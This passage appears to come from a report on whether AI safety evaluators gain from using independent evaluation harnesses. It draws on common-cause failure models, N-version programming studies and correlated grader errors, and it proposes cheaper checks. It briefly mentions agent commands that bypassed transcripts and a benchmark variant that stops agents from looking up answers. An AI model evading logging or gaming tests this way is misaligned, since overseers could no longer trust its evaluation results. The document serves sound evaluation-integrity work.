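To find out which result is right, testers need evidence from outside the comparison. They can read the transcripts for questions where the results differ, as the institutes did, or have people grade the answers. They can also test the scorer on inputs for which they know how it should behave. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking rules that any correct metric must obey, such as the rule that a perfect answer must never lower a similarity score. A tester could feed the benchmark's own reference answers to the scorer and expect full marks, then feed it clearly wrong answers and expect none. This would expose many grading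 bugs without a second harness, but it would not detect a mistake in the reference answers.

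## What a second set of tools would add, and what it would cost

Running a test on a second harness can expose an error, but the extra harness costs money and takes staff time. Whether it is worth having depends on how often a developer and an outside tester would otherwise miss the same problem for the same reason.

Engineers who design safety equipment often estimate this with the beta-factor model, which K.N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model separates failures that affect one device alone from failures with a cause that disables every device at once. For two lines of testing, such as a developer's and an institute's, it gives:

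chance that both miss a problem ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

Here p is the chance that one line of testing misses a problem, such as a dangerous ability, and b is the fraction of its misses that come from a shared cause. The term bp covers the shared misses, and the squared term covers separate misses that happen to coincide. If each line misses 10% of problems, the results are:

| Fraction of misses with a shared cause (b) | Both lines miss the problem |
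|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10% |

These numbers are only illustrations, because b has no established value for AI evaluations. For industrial safety equipment, the international standard IEC 61508 gives values from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the type of part and the precautions taken. Those values come from a checklist for physical equipment and provide little information about software that many organisations copy exactly.

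The closest thing to a measurement of b comes from grader models. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models each erred about 8% of the time and that two erred together about 5% of the time, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models' majority verdict was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

The formula also gives a rough comparison of ways to spend money. Suppose p is 10% and b is 0.5, so both lines miss 5.3% of problems. Adding a third line of testing with the same shared causes lowers this only to 5.0%. Halving b instead lowers it to 3.1%, and halving p, by improving each organisation's tests, lowers it to 2.6%. Better tests reduce both terms of the formula. Rausand and Lundteigen likewise note that removing the root causes of failures reduces both shared and separate failures.

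A second harness would probably not halve b, because testers also share benchmarks, graders and hosting services. If the harness caused a fifth of the shared misses, giving one tester a different harness would lower b from 0.5 to 0.4 and joint misses from 5.3% to 4.4%. But if maintaining the extra harness left both organisations less time to check their tasks, and p rose from 10% to 12% as a result, joint misses would return to 5.3%.

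The model is pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause always disables every line of testing, since a bug in Inspect may affect only testers who use a particular release or scorer.

### Whether separately written programs fail separately

A second harness protects against bugs only if its developers make different mistakes from the developers of the first. Engineers debated this in the 1980s about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs every version and uses the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently.

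Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two American universities wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

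Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. The programs were very reliable, averaging about 700 failures each, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), an article on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

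Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge. The program had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed. The specification was correct, and the students had not copied each other. Programs from the two universities also failed on some of the same cases.

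The result is less discouraging for somebody who wants only two versions. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that two randomly chosen programs failed together on about 13 cases in a million on average, roughly 36 times the rate of about 0.4 expected if failures were independent. But a single program failed on about 700 cases per million, so b was only about 0.02. The separately written programs were far from independent, but they still gave much more protection than the grader models' b of 0.6 would.

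Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. About five years later, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the experiment's student programmers had followed no proper development method, 200 test cases were too few, and better-managed experiments at UCLA had found few identical faults.

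Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. One UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

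Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, drew a more moderate conclusion from nine experiments. He agreed that nobody could assume independence, but found that careful development reduced the number of shared faults. In NASA's experiment, a group of three programs reduced failures only about fourfold compared with a single program. In a later experiment with stricter development and testing, the reduction was about 13-fold.

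Neither result supports claims of near-perfect reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. AI evaluators have a more modest aim and would benefit even if a second harness caught only half of the first one's errors.

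### When AI agents write the second version

Coding agents have made it much cheaper to write a program twice, and cost used to be the main objection to doing so. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification and five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of their 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases.

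The 48 programs also failed together more often than expected, with at least two failing on 429 of the million cases rather than the expected 115. Using different languages or agents did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contained them.

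Using several versions still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But when most programs in a group shared the circle mistake, voting could not correct it.

An institute could therefore ask an agent to write a second scorer from a benchmark's description and expect to catch some errors. It should be more cautious if an agent also wrote the first scorer, since both agents might misread the same ambiguous sentence. The launch program was also only a few hundred lines long. But a harness has to work with dozens of changing services, and somebody must maintain it after the agent writes it.

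### What two harnesses would still share

In N-version programming, every team works from the same specification. Bishop found that this shared specification was a major source of shared faults, and that testing tended to miss them. In one experiment on reactor software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

Separately written evaluation harnesses can likewise fail together if they run the same benchmark. Two teams can write excellent code for SWE-Bench Pro and both mark a correct repair as wrong because the benchmark's test is faulty. OpenAI's audit suggests that this could affect more than a quarter of the benchmark's tasks. Bishop's answer was to seek diversity at a higher level, with systems that work in different ways. For AI testing, this could mean a second set of tasks that measures the same ability, or human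 experts who try to use the model for the dangerous purpose being tested.

A new harness would not replace the graders, which are also shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, which suggests choosing a grader from another company. Hossain and colleagues found almost no advantage in using one among leading models. Moving away from language models may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, a different kind of AI judge, tended to make errors on the same items.

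Two harnesses with unrelated bugs could also go wrong on the same hard tasks. Bishop describes how a program can hide an internal error when its result depends on whether any one of several conditions is true. Something similar can happen when a harness counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the harness wrongly rejects one success on an easy task, the result is still right because other attempts also succeed. On a hard task that the model solves only once, the same error changes the result.

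In an experiment that Bishop helped run, some pairs of faulty programs never failed on the same input, because one could fail only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0. Testers could apply this by pairing a strict scorer with a lenient one. If both accept an answer, or both reject it, their verdict is probably correct, and a person can review the answers on which they disagree.

### The alternatives to Inspect

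The LM Evaluation Harness, or LM Eval, from the research group EleutherAI, is an established alternative for testing open models. Besides grading written answers, it can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question. This avoids a common source of scoring errors, because no code has to find the chosen letter in a paragraph of text. However, it measures something slightly different from the model's written answer, and companies often don't release these probabilities for closed models.

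HELM, from Stanford University, reports several measures for each model, such as accuracy, robustness and bias. Moonshot, Singapore's toolkit, is the only one of these alternatives that safety institutes are known to have used alongside Inspect in a joint test. Harbor is designed for agents that work in containers. Each of the four has its own code for running a test, but a tester may still use the same questions, hosting services and graders with each.

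| Tool | What differs from an Inspect run | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| LM Eval or HELM | Prompts, scoring code, connections to models | Questions, reference answers, software that runs open models |
| Moonshot | Prompts, scoring code, connections to models | Questions, reference answers, often the grader |
| Harbor on its own | Agent loop, tool handling, logs | Instructions, containers and tests for each task |
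| Harbor tasks run in Inspect | Task code, compared with Inspect Evals | Inspect's core library |
| LightEval with its Inspect backend | Some task code | Inspect's core library |

The last two rows offer much less independence than their names suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's list of evaluations includes dozens of Harbor tasks that Inspect can run, so a result labelled "Harbor" may depend on Inspect's model connections and logs.

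Having two versions of a task in one harness is still useful. The list has both Inspect Evals and Harbor versions of SWE-bench Verified and the data-science benchmark DS-1000. It also has two Harbor versions of SWE-Bench Pro, one of which blocks GitHub and hides the code's later history so that agents can't look up the answer. A tester could run both versions of a benchmark and investigate the tasks where the results differ, without installing anything new. This would reveal errors in the task code but not in the core library.

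Some checks of Harbor versions against the originals are small. For RExBench, which tests whether agents can extend published AI research, the list compares two tasks with three runs each. On one task, the agent succeeded in all three Harbor runs and two of the three original runs. A difference of one run can't show whether the versions are equally difficult.

Developers' own tools do not necessarily make outside testing more independent. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, for example. OpenAI published a separate framework, OpenAI Evals, in 2023, but an institute that used it to check OpenAI's results could share more code with OpenAI than if it used Inspect. Independence depends on whether the two organisations testing the same model use different tools, and the total number of harnesses is a poor guide to that.

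### Why Apollo gave up its own framework

Apollo Research experienced the drawbacks of a separate harness before it moved to Inspect. Its own framework was small and suited its needs, but its engineers had to solve the same problems as everyone else, such as running many tasks at once and building secure sandboxes. Apollo also had to rewrite its tests for its partners' frameworks, which it described as "quite painful". A common framework would also let teams compare code and discuss methods more easily.

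Inspect already had features that Apollo's framework lacked, including web browsing and a mode in which a person approves an agent's actions. Apollo expected Inspect to gain more features that would have taken months to build. During the trial, Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added many requested features by the next morning.

Apollo also considered the drawbacks. It would have less control over the design and would have to wait for others to add features. A general tool might be more complicated than one built for a single team, and moving old tests would introduce new bugs. Apollo's published list does not include the loss of an independent implementation, although outside evaluators like Apollo exist partly to check developers' work. The omission is understandable, because Apollo would have paid for the whole framework itself, while others would have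 received most of the benefit of an independent check.

Zhao and colleagues studied 57 harnesses and found that 41.4% of the issues users reported arose in the stage where a harness connects to models, datasets and graders. This suggests that a second harness would add work at that stage. Almost half of the problems with preparing models involved remote services, for instance when a company changed its interface or limited the number of requests. A team with two harnesses would have to deal with each such change twice. Writing the scoring code is a smaller part of the work, and the easiest part for a team to duplicate on its own.

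### Cheaper checks

An organisation can get part of the protection of a second set of tools by writing a second scorer and applying it to saved logs. If the scorer is ordinary code, this requires no new calls to a model. Both scorers grade the same answers, so any difference comes from the grading and not from chance. Zhao and colleagues found that algorithmic errors were the leading cause of issues in the stage where harnesses grade answers and calculate scores, so this stage is a good place to look for errors.

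Testers should investigate every difference in results instead of accepting the majority verdict. Bishop compares experiments that tested several versions of a program against each other. When researchers analysed all the programs after each disagreement, they found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as found only if a correct majority outvoted the faulty program, and they found 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270. The experiments also differed in their programs and other procedures, so the voting rule may explain only part of the gap.

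A second scorer can only grade what the log contains. UK AISI's changelog lists fixes for agent commands that could bypass the transcript, sandbox events that Inspect dropped, and a log-reading function that missed some samples. A tester who reads the log with Inspect's own function could also miss samples. A simple safeguard would be to compare the number of samples in the log with the number in the dataset.

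Testing the scorer on known answers, including empty and oddly formatted ones, takes even less work. Testers can also plant faults to find out how good their checks are. Suppose two organisations each check a copy of a test with 40 planted faults. Each misses 10, including 6 that both miss. If their misses were independent, they would be expected to share 2.5, and the formula gives a b of about 0.55. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but this exercise would let evaluators replace the guesses with a measured value.

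To check model connections, prompts and tools, testers need to run the model on a second harness, but a random sample of questions may be enough. If a fault affects a fraction f of the questions, the chance that a sample of n questions includes at least one affected question is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A sample of 100 would almost certainly include one if the fault affects 5% of questions. If the fault affects 1%, the chance is about 63% with 100 questions and 95% with 300. At $10 per run, roughly what the UK institute pays for long hacking tasks, 100 extra runs would cost $1,000.

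The sample is harder to interpret when it tests agents, because an agent could fail on one harness and succeed on the other by chance. Somebody has to read both transcripts, which adds to the work.

Staying on a fixed version helps protect an institute from faults introduced by updates. Before installing a new release, the institute can grade old logs with both versions and look at every verdict that changes, so that it notices new scoring bugs before they affect a real test. This check can't find bugs that both versions share, and an institute that stays on an old version for too long may be unable to test the newest models.

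Publishing the settings takes very little work and lets outsiders run the other checks. Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to make comparisons between agents fair. Testers can run every model in one specified scaffold, or they can run several models in several scaffolds and report how much each contributes to the results. They want testers to disclose the scaffold in either case, but they do not want everyone to use the same one. They also warn that adding more benchmarks won't necessarily average out the effects of undisclosed scaffolds.

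The checks differ in which faults they can reveal:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it would miss | New model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scorer on saved logs | Grading and averaging errors | Missing records, wrong reference answers, a weak agent | None |
| Scorer tests with known answers | Grading errors that the testers thought of | Unexpected answer formats | None |
| Old logs graded before an upgrade | New grading errors | Errors in both versions | None |
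| Second harness on a sample | Errors in prompts, tools and model connections as well | Rare errors, wrong reference answers | Some |
| Full second harness | The same errors, including rarer ones | Wrong reference answers, shared hosting faults | All |
| Different tasks for the same ability | Effects of faulty or memorised tasks | Errors in a shared core library | All |

Most organisations would do well to start with the checks that need no new model runs. A full second harness makes more sense for a few results with serious consequences, such as a finding that a model is too weak at hacking to need stronger safeguards. Even then, if both harnesses would run the same tasks, an organisation may get more from spending the money on new tasks.

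### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI testing deals more with who runs a test than with the software they use. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US standards agency NIST recommends involving independent assessors or staff who did not build the system, and documenting the tools used for testing. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for independent external evaluators for the models with the greatest risks, with some exceptions. Neither appears to require an external evaluator to use different software from the developer's.

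Standards for industrial safety equipment go further. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, practically all of them require engineers to account for common-cause failures. The checklist in IEC 61508 has 37 questions, nine of them about diversity and redundancy. The more precautions engineers take, the lower the estimate of shared failures. Critics find some questions ambiguous and the scores arbitrary. Some industries avoid using different equipment for the same job because the added complexity can cause mistakes during maintenance.

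A comparable rule for AI testing could require external evaluators to list any harness version, task code, agent or grader they share with the developer, without requiring them to use a second harness. Evaluators already have most of this information in their logs, and readers could use it to judge how much weight to give a matching result.
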